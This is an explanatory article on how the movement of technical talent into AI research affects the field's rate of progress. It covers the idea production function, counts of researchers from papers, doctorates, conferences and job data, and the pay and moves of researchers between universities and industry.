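# Talent migration into AI research and its effect on the field's rate of progress

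## How the number of researchers is related to progress

Talent migration into AI research is the movement of technically able people into work on machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some come straight from university, and others leave physics, mathematics or ordinary software jobs. A growing share of technically able people made this move during the 2010s and 2020s. The field presumably advanced faster as a result, but it is not obvious how much faster or for how long. A field that doubles its researchers might advance twice as fast or hardly faster at all, and any speed it gains may fade. Economists have studied the same problem for computer chips, crops and whole economies since the 1990s, and one equation from their work is enough to state most of the disagreement precisely.

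### Stock, share and inflow

Claims about talent often confuse four quantities that behave differently. Technical talent (T) is the number of people, in any field, who can do research-level quantitative or computing work. The researcher stock (L) is the number of people doing AI research at a given time. The talent share (s) is the fraction of technical talent that works on AI research, so L = s × T. The inflow is the number of people who enter AI research in a year, either as new graduates or from another field.

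Suppose a country has one million technically able people, and 20,000 of them (the stock) do AI research, a share of 2%. Over the next year, 5,000 people enter AI research (the inflow), 1,000 leave it, and the country's technical talent grows by 1%. The stock rises by 20% to 24,000, and the share rises to about 2.4%. Nearly all of the growth in the stock comes from the rising share, because the talent pool grows by only 1%.

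If 5,000 people keep arriving and 1,000 keep leaving each year, the stock reaches 40,000 after five years, and the next 4,000 people add only 10% to it. The stock's growth rate therefore falls when the inflow is steady, and it can rise or fall in a year with a record number of entrants. If the stock grows much faster than T, it must be drawing on a rising share of T, and that share can only rise so far.

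### What counts as output

Papers are the easiest product of research to count, but a paper count may track the number of researchers more closely than it tracks progress. A field with twice as many researchers will usually publish many more papers, even if half of those papers add nothing.

Algorithmic efficiency (A) is a better measure of progress in methods. It is how little computing power a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tracks Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024 and finds that later versions reach the same playing strength with less computing power. If an engine once needed 100 seconds to find a move of a given quality and now needs ten on the same machine, it has become ten times as efficient.

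AI models improve through both better methods and more computing power, so crediting researchers with the whole improvement overstates their contribution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates the two separately. By its figures, the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, while the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. Together, these make models improve as if their computing power grew more than tenfold a year, but better algorithms account for only the threefold part. The paper adds another threefold for improvements after the main training run, such as better prompting and the use of tools, based on an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic.

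### The idea production function

Research differs from most work in that one person's result can serve everyone at once. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine essay on the economics of innovation, explains the point with a car factory. A company that builds a second factory must pay for more workers and more machines, but it can use the old design of the car again for nothing. This is why economists who study growth give the number of researchers a place of its own, in an equation that they call the idea production function:

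growth rate of A = α R^λ A^(−β)

Erdil and colleagues take this form from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 for total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Others have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine. The left side is the percentage by which the technology improves in a year. R is research effort, which combines all inputs to research, mainly researchers and computing power. The two exponents are the important parameters, since the constant α only makes the units fit.

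The exponent λ measures crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so a technology improving by 10% a year would improve by about 14% instead. Reaching 20% would take four times the original effort. Crowding occurs when two teams chase the same result, or when one step of the work can't begin until another is finished. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which pooled many earlier estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

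Crowding depends on how many people work at the same time. Ten people working for ten years and a hundred people working for one year both supply a hundred person-years. With λ at 0.5, and ignoring rising difficulty, the small group makes about three times as much progress, because it works for ten years at a rate of √10 while the large group works for one year at a rate of √100. A sudden rush of entrants therefore produces less progress than the same labour spread over a longer period.

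The exponent β measures rising difficulty. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep up the same percentage growth forever, whatever level the technology has already reached. The economist Paul Romer's 1990 model is this case, with λ at 1. If β is 1, the same effort yields half the percentage growth once the technology has doubled. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, describe how earlier discoveries give researchers something to build on ("standing on the shoulders of giants") but also use up the easier finds ("fishing out"). These two forces cancel when β is exactly 1. The same group of researchers then adds the same absolute amount every year, and percentage growth falls only because that amount is a smaller part of a larger total.

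Suppose a field doubles its effort once and holds it there, with λ = 0.5, β = 1, and the technology improving by 10% a year at the moment of the doubling. The rate jumps to 14%. About three years later, the technology is 41% better than at the doubling and further progress is proportionally harder, so the rate is back to 10%. Without the extra effort, it would have fallen below 8% by then. The gap between the two growth rates keeps closing, and eventually the technology is about 41% better than it would otherwise have been but improves no faster.

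Research effort has to keep growing for the rate of progress to stay constant. If the left side of the equation is constant, the right side must be too, so R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. This means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology. The technology's growth rate divided by that of effort is therefore r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. When effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the example r is 0.5, so progress of 10% a year requires effort to grow by about 20% a year, which means it must keep doubling in less than four years.

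### Why steady progress can need ever more researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that β is above zero. It compares the growth of several technologies with the research effort behind them. Its main example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Transistor density grew by a steady 35% or so a year from 1971 to 2014, as Asterisk explains, while the growth per researcher fell by about 7% a year.

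Bloom and colleagues calculated the "18 times" figure from semiconductor firms' research spending, which they divided by wages to get an "effective" number of researchers. The figure is therefore not quite a head count, and is closer to R than to L.

Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled a little over four times, so r is about five. In the same study, yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research effort grew between sixfold and 24-fold depending on the crop. Yields less than doubled in that time, so r is between about a fifth and a third. Chips and crops both improved steadily as research effort grew, but the return on each doubling of effort differs by a factor of fifteen or more. Some of that difference surely comes from the choice of measure, since transistors per chip and bushels per acre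 are not comparable units. Erdil and colleagues consider this method, which divides one growth rate by the other, good only for rough estimates.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Over 45 years of US firms' patenting, they find that patents per unit of research input have risen on average, but that firms' growth has declined after controlling for growth in patents. On this account, firms still find ideas as readily as before but grow less from them. The objection is strongest when A is an economic quantity such as productivity, and weaker when engineers can measure the technology directly, as they can with transistor density.

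Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on Bloom and colleagues' work, raises the separate question of whether constant percentage growth should be the benchmark for "harder". This is a fair objection to the word, because with β at 1 a researcher adds as much as ever in absolute terms, and most people would not call that a decline. But keeping a field's percentage rate of progress constant still takes more effort every year.

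Newcomers to research may be less able than the people already there, which matters more to a field growing by recruitment. Ekerdt and Wu find that the share of the US labour force in research has tripled since the 1960s, and estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by about 49% from 1960 to 2017. Together, these figures imply that the share weighted by ability rose only about one and a half times. Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. People who left research for other graduate work earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that marginal researchers are less able than average. Part of the fall in research productivity would then reflect a change in who does research, and that part should end once the share stops rising. Separating this effect from the rising difficulty of research lowers β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and raises the long-run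 growth predicted by a broad class of models by a factor of 1.85.

The 49% figure should not be applied to AI, because it comes mainly from the expansion of American college education. Among college graduates, the share doing research fell, which slightly raised researchers' average ability. A physicist who moves to machine learning differs from a marginal college entrant who becomes an engineer. In the July 2026 appendix to their paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) look for the same decline in patent data. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s drew roughly 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year the patents were granted. They call this only suggestive, because the later inventors may have had less experience.

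The estimate of r also depends on whom you count. For chess engines, the input could be the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs, and Erdil and colleagues see a case for each. In a young field, the narrow count can grow far faster because it starts so small, and the same progress then yields a much lower estimate of r. Some progress also comes from ideas developed outside the field, such as the neural-network methods that made Stockfish's efficiency jump when its developers added them in 2020. A count of people also leaves out the computing power they use for experiments.

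Because of these problems, Erdil and colleagues report, researchers often cannot find any input series that fits a technology's history significantly better than an equation with λ set to zero, in which research effort has no effect. This is probably because the data are too sparse and noisy, or the input series match the real effort too poorly, rather than because research effort is useless. The choice of what to count as research effort therefore depends a good deal on prior judgment.

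## How much technical talent has moved into machine learning

AI researchers need no licence, so there is no register of them. Estimates of L and s have to come from papers, degrees, job advertisements and company payrolls, and the definition of AI research differs between these sources. Some measure the stock of researchers, others measure the inflow, and only a few measure a share. Nearly all show growth, but the rates range from about 3% to nearly 80% a year.

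### Papers and their authors

The broadest count covers all of computer science. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) used 7.18 million English-language papers from 1990 to 2025 in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work that gives each paper a main topic. They sorted 184 of these topics into three families: AI, systems (including networks, databases, security and software engineering) and theory. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. The rise began in the year that researchers introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models.

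AI's share of computer science papers is a rough proxy for its share of technical talent, since it covers only one technical field and counts papers rather than people. It would overstate AI's share of computer scientists if AI researchers publish more papers each than their colleagues in systems or theory.

The rise in the share is more reliable than its level. Lu and colleagues' AI family includes neural networks and reinforcement learning, but also fuzzy logic, QR codes, banknote recognition and educational robotics. Under this broad definition, AI already made up two-fifths of the discipline before large language models existed. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex for 255 machine-learning techniques and found them in only 15% of computer-science publications. That figure covers the whole period from 1990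 to 2025, so the many early years lower it. The keyword search also misses any paper whose abstract names no technique on the list. Still, the list is broad enough to include linear and logistic regression. Much of the gap between 15% and 55% must come from different definitions.

Of the 4.9 million papers that Méndez Isla and colleagues found in the same search, only 28% belong to computer science, while engineering accounts for 23% and medicine for 15%. Many of these papers presumably apply existing methods and do little to improve them. But an engineer who now spends most of the week training neural networks has in some sense moved into machine learning, and a study confined to computer science would leave that engineer out.

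To track moves between fields, Lu and colleagues label each author by field for every year in which they published. Someone who writes three database papers and one AI paper in 2016 is labeled a systems researcher for that year. If AI papers dominate the author's next active year, that counts as a change of field. Among 3.7 million authors with at least two papers, Lu and colleagues count 918,862 changes, 53.81% of them into AI.

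Over 36 years, AI gained at least about 70,000 more moves than it lost. About 494,000 changes of field ended in AI, and about 424,000 ended in systems or theory. The net gain is 70,000 if all of those 424,000 were departures from AI, and larger if some were moves between systems and theory. These counts don't mean that half of all computer scientists moved, or that AI gained half a million people.

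Many authors who change fields will end up in a large field simply because it is large. If authors picked their topics at random each year, with half of all papers in AI, 35% in systems and 15% in theory, about 41% of changes would end in AI. The observed 54% is well above that, so AI does seem to draw people in, but less strongly than the raw percentage suggests.

The method also exaggerates some moves. An author who publishes one paper a year gets a new label whenever that paper falls into another family, and a brief move into AI and back counts as two changes. The method may also miss the moves that matter most for the size of the field. A physicist whose first computer-science paper is about neural networks enters the data as a new author, just as a graduate student would. Lu and colleagues therefore measure movement within computer science much better than movement into it.

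Lu and colleagues describe the typical researcher who moves into AI as mid-career, which conflicts with their definition of academic age. Their statistical model relates the chance of moving to academic age, earlier standing, current output and time spent in the present field, and the chance peaks at an academic age of 31.8. "Mid-career" might describe a 32-year-old, but they define academic age as the number of years since a researcher's first publication. Someone who first published at 25 would reach the peak at about 57, so on this definition the people most likely to move are near the end of their careers.

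Younger researchers' low measured chance of moving into AI may result from how the model is built. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the model includes researchers who already work on AI and so cannot move into it. If younger researchers more often start out in AI, that alone would lower their measured chance of moving. The model also predicts individual moves poorly, with a fit of 0.044 on a scale where 1 would be perfect, so the age result is weak evidence under either reading.

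Lu and colleagues rank computer scientists by how much they published in earlier years, and find that those around the 82nd percentile were the most likely to move into AI. Ekerdt and Wu find that the additional people drawn into a growing research workforce tend to be less able. Publication counts are only a loose guide to ability, but they give no sign that AI is drawing mainly on weaker researchers from neighbouring subfields.

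### New doctorates

Doctoral degrees measure the part of the inflow that comes directly from research training. The best-known source is the Taulbee survey, which the Computing Research Association runs among North American university departments. In the 2022–23 academic year, 28% of new doctorates in computer science, computer engineering and information were in AI or machine learning, the most popular specialty (Inside Higher Ed, 2024). AI-related specialties still had the largest share in the 2025 survey, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*.

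The share is much smaller in US official statistics. NCSES, the federal statistics centre for science and engineering, counts 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, of which only 295 (11%) were in artificial intelligence. The gap probably comes more from how graduates are classified than from what they study. The Taulbee survey asks about research specialty, whereas the official table may well count a graduate with a thesis on reinforcement learning under "computer science", which has 1,772 doctorates.

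The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, published in January 2025, supports the same point with another official data set. It counts just 205 doctorates in "artificial intelligence" in 2022, compared with 1,484 in "computer science", and treats many of the latter as potential AI researchers. The figures of 205 for 2022 and 295 for 2024 come from different surveys, so the 44% difference between them does not reliably show growth.

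The Council of Economic Advisers reviewed 2,320 fields of study and classed 154 as relevant to AI software or hardware. Between 2010 and 2022, bachelor's degrees in these fields more than doubled, master's degrees rose by 71%, and doctorates rose by 48%, or a little over 3% a year. These totals are far too broad to measure the number of AI researchers, because they include fields such as chemical engineering and even occupational safety technology, and count graduates whatever job they take afterwards. They are still quite useful for measuring how fast the pool of potential researchers grows.

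According to the same report, doctorates relevant to AI software grew by 2.9% a year from 2015 to 2022, and bachelor's and master's degrees by a little over 8%. Job advertisements for AI software work grew by 31.7% a year. If employers filled even a modest part of those jobs, they must have drawn a rising share of people with relevant degrees into AI.

Compounded over seven years, growth of 31.7% a year would bring the number of advertisements asking for AI skills to almost seven times its 2015 level by 2022. But according to the same report, these advertisements rose by only 257% from 2015 to 2023, to about three and a half times their starting level, or 17% a year. Both figures can be right if advertisements fell by nearly half in 2023, or if the higher figure is a simple average of very uneven years. The lower figure is safer for the whole period. Total job advertisements grew by 52% over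 the same eight years, so the share asking for AI skills rose to about 2.3 times its starting level.

Taulbee totals depend on which departments respond. Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* reports that the response rate has ranged from 61% to 83% since 2004. A rise from the bottom of that range to the top could increase the reported number of graduates by about a third, even if the actual number stayed the same. The 2025 survey avoids this problem by following the same 63 departments from 2020 onwards. Their computer science doctorates rose from 897 to 1,351, or about 8.5% a year.

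That growth is unlikely to last. New admissions to computer-science doctorates in the same departments peaked at 1,714 in 2021 and fell to 1,446 by 2025. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* attributes the current record number of degrees to the large classes admitted in the early 2020s, which are now graduating. More people apparently want to enter than the departments will take. Doctoral applications to the 63 departments rose by 78% between 2022 and 2025, although one person may apply to many departments.

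Master's programmes react faster because they take a year or two. The number of people completing a US master's degree in AI nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). But the Computing Research Association reports that total enrolment in computer-science master's programmes fell by about 26% in 2025, partly because of visa problems and a sharp drop in new students. A single year's jump in degrees can therefore be a poor guide to how many people will enter the field a few years later.

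Degree counts also miss people who become researchers without a degree. The Council of Economic Advisers mentions that OpenAI has hired researchers just out of high school. Counts of AI doctorates exclude anyone who earned a doctorate in another subject and moved to AI later.

### Conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and the growth of these conferences is the most common evidence that the field is expanding. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, an increase of 87%. But its acceptance rate also rose, from 21.6% to 25.6%. Dividing accepted papers by the acceptance rate shows that submissions grew from about 6,600 to 10,400, an increase of 58%. That is 16% a year, compared with 23% a year for accepted papers. Submissions better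 reflect how much research people are doing, because the organisers decide how many papers to accept.

Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, finds that the main family of conferences on natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text and speech) published about 975 papers in 2015 and over 8,700 in 2025, an increase of about 24% a year. The number of language papers at general machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS, grew roughly twentyfold over the same decade, or about 35% a year.

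Some of this growth came from people who were already in the field. Jurgens followed 4,181 established language researchers, each with at least three papers on the subject between 2015 and 2020. They published about 4% of their papers at general machine-learning conferences in 2015 and 31% in 2025. When such a researcher sends a paper to NeurIPS instead of a language conference, NeurIPS grows but the number of AI researchers stays the same. An estimate of L based on one conference's growth would count this as migration into AI.

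New places to publish also raise the totals. In 2020 the language conferences began to publish sound papers that did not make the main programme in a second tier called Findings. Between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026, the share of established researchers' papers that appeared in Findings rose by 14.8 percentage points, while the share in the main programme fell by 19.2 points. Without Findings, some of these papers would have gone to another conference or remained unpublished.

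If each researcher puts their name on more papers every year, papers and submissions will grow faster than the number of researchers. Conference growth is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of growth in the number of people who publish at those conferences.

### Jobs and company staff

Much AI work never leads to a paper. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) try to count everyone in the United States who helps build AI systems, excluding people who only use them. Experts first labelled 1,023 job advertisements by hand, mainly by the duties described. The team then wrote more than 60 rules to label another 50,000 automatically, and trained a classifier on the results.

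The classifier identifies 1.6 million (0.3%) of about 485 million US job advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026 as being for AI development. In 2025 there were 331,445 such advertisements, or 0.8% of that year's total. The share dipped in 2023 but has grown since 2024.

Job advertisements show which workers employers want, not how many people already do the job. Rathinam and Kinoshita therefore estimate employment by assuming that AI development makes up the same share of jobs in an occupation as it does of advertisements. If half of the advertisements for data scientists involve AI development, they count half of all working data scientists as AI developers. Adding up the occupations gives about 519,000 people in March 2026, or 0.3% of US employment.

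The assumption is doubtful for a growing field, because new kinds of work tend to be more common among vacancies than among existing jobs. That would make the estimate too high. Errors by the classifier could also inflate it. Its developers tested it on 108 advertisements, roughly half of them for AI development, and about 86% of those it marked as AI were correctly marked. In the full data, fewer than one advertisement in 200 is for AI development. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary advertisement in a thousand as AI, these errors would make up about 30% of the 1.6 million. The test was too small to rule out an error rate that low.

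CSET used to count everyone in a list of relevant occupations as an AI worker. That method would give nearly 28 million AI workers today, more than 50 times CSET's new count. Comparing an old CSET figure with the new one would therefore wrongly suggest that the AI workforce had shrunk drastically.

Even 519,000 is probably far more than the number of AI researchers in the United States. Data scientists and data engineers are the largest groups in that count, which also includes engineering vice-presidents and some project managers. Very few of these people can have AI doctorates. The departments that answered the 2025 Taulbee survey awarded 2,198 computing doctorates, and if 28% were still in AI, about 600 went to AI specialists. Most people who build AI systems must have entered the field another way, such as through a master's degree or an ordinary software job.

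The companies that train the largest models have grown fastest. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in early 2025, growth of nearly 80% a year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled their staff over a similar period.

Staff numbers exaggerate the growth of research effort because a company with a popular product also hires salespeople, lawyers and support staff. Suppose half of OpenAI's employees did research in 2021 and only a fifth did in 2025. Its researchers would have increased from 150 to 600, or about 41% a year. Hiring a researcher from Google also increases OpenAI's count without increasing the field's. Erdil and colleagues faced the same choice between a narrow and a wide count in their work on chess engines.

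### The most able people

Claims about talent migration are often about a much smaller group, the very best mathematicians, physicists and programmers. According to these claims, AI has attracted an unusual share of them, and they contribute disproportionately to progress.

Testing this requires a group defined before its members choose a field, such as everyone who won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2010, or who placed near the top of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. One could count how many of them worked on AI ten years later, then do the same for the medallists of 2015. If 5% of the first group and 20% of the second had moved into AI, AI's share of medallists would have quadrupled.

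MacroPolo's tracker, the source people most often use when they discuss top AI talent, covers only people who have already chosen AI. It samples authors of NeurIPS papers as top-tier researchers, roughly the best 20% in AI, and records where they studied and where they work. For example, researchers with a first degree from China made up 29% of these top AI researchers in 2019 and 47% in 2022. Because the sample excludes people who chose other fields, such as physicists who stayed in physics or olympiad medallists who went into finance, it can't show what share of technical talent has moved into AI.

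The tracker's percentages would therefore be the same whether AI took 5% or 50% of the world's best young mathematicians, as long as they came from the same countries and went to the same countries. A change in the total number of authors would not reveal this share either, because it depends on how many papers NeurIPS accepts. The conference accepted 87% more papers in 2022 than in 2019, so it could admit many researchers whose papers it would have rejected three years earlier.

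People with doctorates in physics and mathematics would form larger groups to study than medalists do. The Survey of Earned Doctorates, which NCSES sponsors with three other federal agencies, already records graduates' plans after the degree. A good measure has to cover a longer period, because plans made at graduation don't show whether a physicist joins an AI company after three years in a university post.

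We can't calculate this missing share from the doctorate, conference and job counts, because none of them follows a fixed group of able people from before they chose a field. Lu and colleagues' result on standing comes closest, but it covers only people who already publish in computer science. AI's share of top talent has plausibly risen at least as fast as its share of technical people in general, given how selective the leading companies are. But the evidence for this is circumstantial, and the size of the rise is unknown.

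### Growth rates compared

Estimates of how much progress each researcher produces depend heavily on the choice of measure. A stock that grows by 16% a year doubles in about four and a half years, while one that grows by 78% doubles in about 14 months.

A reasonable guess is that the number of people publishing AI research grew by 15% to 25% a year, with the lower half of that range more likely if researchers now write more papers each. The pool of people with relevant doctorates grew by only about 3% a year. If both figures are roughly right, the share of that pool working on AI rose by about 12% to 21% a year, and the pool's expansion explains only a small part of the field's growth.

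The annual rates in the table are compound rates calculated from the first and last year of each series.

| Measure | What it tracks | Period | Total change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-relevant US doctorates (Council of Economic Advisers) | Additions to the talent pool | 2010–2022 | +48% | 3% |
| AI's share of computer-science papers (Lu and colleagues) | Share of a discipline's output | 2017–2025 | 40% to over 55% | 4% |
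| Computer-science doctorates in 63 departments (Computing Research Association) | Newly trained researchers, all specialties | 2020–2025 | +51% | 8.5% |
| NeurIPS submissions (calculated from MacroPolo) | Research output | 2019–2022 | +58% | 16% |
| US job advertisements asking for AI skills (Council of Economic Advisers) | Demand for workers | 2015–2023 | +257% | 17% |
| NeurIPS accepted papers (MacroPolo) | Published output | 2019–2022 | +87% | 23% |
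| Papers at language conferences (Jurgens) | Published output | 2015–2025 | Ninefold | 24% |
| Language papers at general machine-learning conferences (Jurgens) | Published output, including changes of venue | 2015–2025 | Twentyfold | 35% |
| OpenAI employees | Staff of one company, all roles | 2021–2025 | Tenfold | 78% |

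## What draws people in, and how quickly supply responds

AI research has grown mainly by attracting a larger share of the people who could do it. Many join because they find the subject interesting. Others come for the pay, and its effect is easier to measure. Economists measure it with the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when their pay rises by one percent. A 10% rise in pay brings in about 5% more researchers if the elasticity is 0.5, and about 20% more if it is 2.

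Pay rises when employers expect more from research. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) dates the sharp rise in top AI salaries to the same years, when large image collections, fast graphics chips and better algorithms came together and companies such as Google and Microsoft expanded their research teams. In 2013 Hinton sold his start-up to Google and joined the company with two of his students.

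### How long each response takes

Higher pay can increase the number of AI researchers in three ways. People who already have the skills can switch fields, which takes months or a few years. Students can choose a doctorate in AI, which takes five years or more. Researchers can move from abroad, as quickly as visa rules allow. The elasticity of supply should therefore be much lower after one year than after ten.

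Miserocchi, Noray and Wu measured how fast companies hire researchers once their work becomes visible. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (2026), they followed about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020, and compared those who had a paper accepted with similar authors who were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. They were all already doing AI research, so a physicist who has to retrain would take longer to make the move.

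Young people respond most to changes in pay. During the software boom of the late 1990s, computer scientists' median earnings rose by 12% to 15% relative to engineers', according to the National Academies' *Assessing and Responding to the Growth of Computer Science Undergraduate Enrollments* (2018). Employment also grew quickly, then stagnated, and the number of computer scientists aged 23 to 29 fluctuated more than the total. Younger workers have less experience in other fields to give up and more years to benefit from higher pay.

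Doctoral training is too slow to meet a sudden rise in demand. Miserocchi and colleagues report that about 4,000 people a year earn US doctorates in computer science or electrical engineering. If higher pay persuaded departments and students to raise that number to 5,000, the first extra graduates would not reach employers for at least five years, by which time the field could have doubled in size. Many of them would also specialise in something other than AI.

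The delay between enrolling and graduating can also produce too many graduates. Students choose a subject when pay is high and finish together years later, when their numbers may push pay down and discourage the next class. Economists call this cycle a cobweb. American computer-science departments may be in one now, with large classes graduating while new admissions fall.

Akcigit and colleagues estimate that the number of AI researchers in American industry rose by about 10,500 between 2001–2010 and 2011–2021, and that immigrants made up about three-fifths of the increase. US-born researchers account for about 4,300 of it, Chinese-born researchers for 2,300 and Indian-born researchers for 1,200. Birthplace doesn't show when the immigrants arrived, but many presumably came as students, so they too had to finish their training before joining industry.

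Immigration adds more AI researchers to the receiving country than to the world. When someone who did AI research in Beijing moves to California to do it there, the American total rises by one but the world total stays the same. The world total rises only if that person would otherwise have worked on something else.

### The move from universities to companies

Akcigit and colleagues have the best data on pay. They linked people whose papers appear in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large catalogue of publications, to the payroll records that American employers file for unemployment insurance. They count someone as an AI researcher if that person has published more in AI, or a related subject such as computer vision or data science, than in any other field. They could follow 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, even after those researchers stopped publishing.

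The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means every employer except higher education institutions and a few kinds of training school, so it includes hospitals as well as technology companies.

Pay grew most at the top, as the table shows. Its figures are annual earnings in 2015 dollars, from Akcigit and colleagues.

| AI researchers | 2001 | 2021 | Change |
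|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million | +226% |
| Top 10%, industry | $236,300 | $517,300 | +119% |
| Top 1%, universities | $301,000 | $392,000 | +30% |
| Top 10%, universities | $183,500 | $185,700 | +1% |

The pay gap between the top 1% of AI researchers in industry and the top 1% in universities grew fivefold, from about $294,000 to $1.5 million, while the same gap among scientists in all fields grew by 75%. Some of the AI increase may reflect rising share prices, because the payroll records include company shares that employees receive as pay. Rewards lower down the pay scale are smaller but still large. AI researchers who left a university for industry earned 63% more three years later than similar researchers who moved to another university. Among scientists in general, that premium was 23%.

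These payroll data end in 2021. Evidence on top pay in later years comes mainly from the press. For example, Akcigit and colleagues cite a May 2025 Reuters report that OpenAI, Google and xAI were spending millions to recruit "superstar" researchers. Such reports cover offers to a few people, so they provide little evidence about the typical researcher.

As pay rose, so did the share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry, from about 2.2% a year around 2010 to 3.4% by 2021. Among those under 40, the rate reached 6.6%, six times the rate for older researchers. After 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, young researchers' moves to large, long-established companies increased by 46%, while their moves to other firms stayed flat. Roughly 70% of those who left were still in industry up to five years later.

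*Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay on these departures, cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers are 100 times as likely to move to industry the following year as researchers with average citations who are ten years in. This compares one of the most mobile groups with one of the least mobile. If the less mobile group's chance of leaving is very small, the more mobile group's chance could still be small too.

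Departures from universities cannot explain most of the growth in industry. If about 10,000 AI researchers work in universities and 3% leave for industry each year, industry gains about 300 people a year, or 3,000 in a decade. Akcigit and colleagues counted about 12,000 AI researchers in industry in the early 2010s and 22,500 in 2020–21, an increase of about 10,500. Most of the other new industry researchers probably joined companies straight after their studies or published their first paper while working for one.

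Miserocchi and colleagues' data on 150,000 computer-science authors fit this explanation. The share working in universities three years after finishing a doctorate fell from 61% in 2005 to 47% in 2020, while the share at the six largest technology companies rose from 5% to 11%.

A move from a university to a company leaves the stock of AI researchers (L) unchanged, because the person stays in the field.

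### Researchers who stop publishing

Research output becomes harder to see after researchers move to industry. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who left permanently for industry with academics who moved to another university. Three years after the move, those who went to industry published 65% fewer papers a year and received 530% more patents, relative to the comparison group.

The percentage increase in patents looks large because these researchers rarely patented before moving. They then averaged 2.09 papers and just 0.06 patents a year, so the percentages amount to about 1.4 fewer papers and a third of a patent more each year. The patent estimate is also very imprecise because there are so few patents to count. Its standard error implies a 95% range from roughly 120% to 1,700%.

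Miserocchi and colleagues find a similar decline with different data. Five years after a move to one of the six large companies, researchers published about 57% less than those who had taken tenure-track university posts. Their AI papers fell by 46% and their other computer-science papers by 65%. By a rough calculation, these moves reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,050 a year. Miserocchi and colleagues caution that some researchers may have published more than usual to attract an offer, which would exaggerate the later fall.

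Because of this decline, paper counts understate the growth in the number of researchers. Companies employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and produced 27% of AI papers, according to Akcigit and colleagues. By the end of the 2010s, they employed 68% and produced 32%. The average company researcher therefore published about 40% as much as the average university researcher in 2001, but only about 22% as much by the end of the 2010s. If output per university researcher stayed constant, average output across the field fell by a third, or a little over 2% a year. At that rate, if the number of researchers grew by 15% a year, the number of papers would grow by only about 12%.

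That correction is small compared with the field's growth, and university researchers now putting their names on more papers would have the opposite effect. The correction matters much more for the leading companies. A study that tracks people through their papers may wrongly count a researcher who joins a company and stops publishing as having left the field.

The papers that movers do publish also seem to change. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Jurowetzki and three colleagues, finds that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to move, and that their later work is less novel and has less impact. According to Miserocchi and colleagues, the earlier *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, found that a move raises citations only temporarily. Miserocchi and colleagues themselves find that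 people who join the six large companies later publish more highly cited AI papers, but fewer in other areas of computing.

None of this shows that researchers do worse work after they move. A company has good reason to keep its most valuable methods secret, so its published papers may well be its less original research. People who move after a few exceptionally successful years would also tend to return to more ordinary results wherever they worked.

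### When extra money raises pay instead of research

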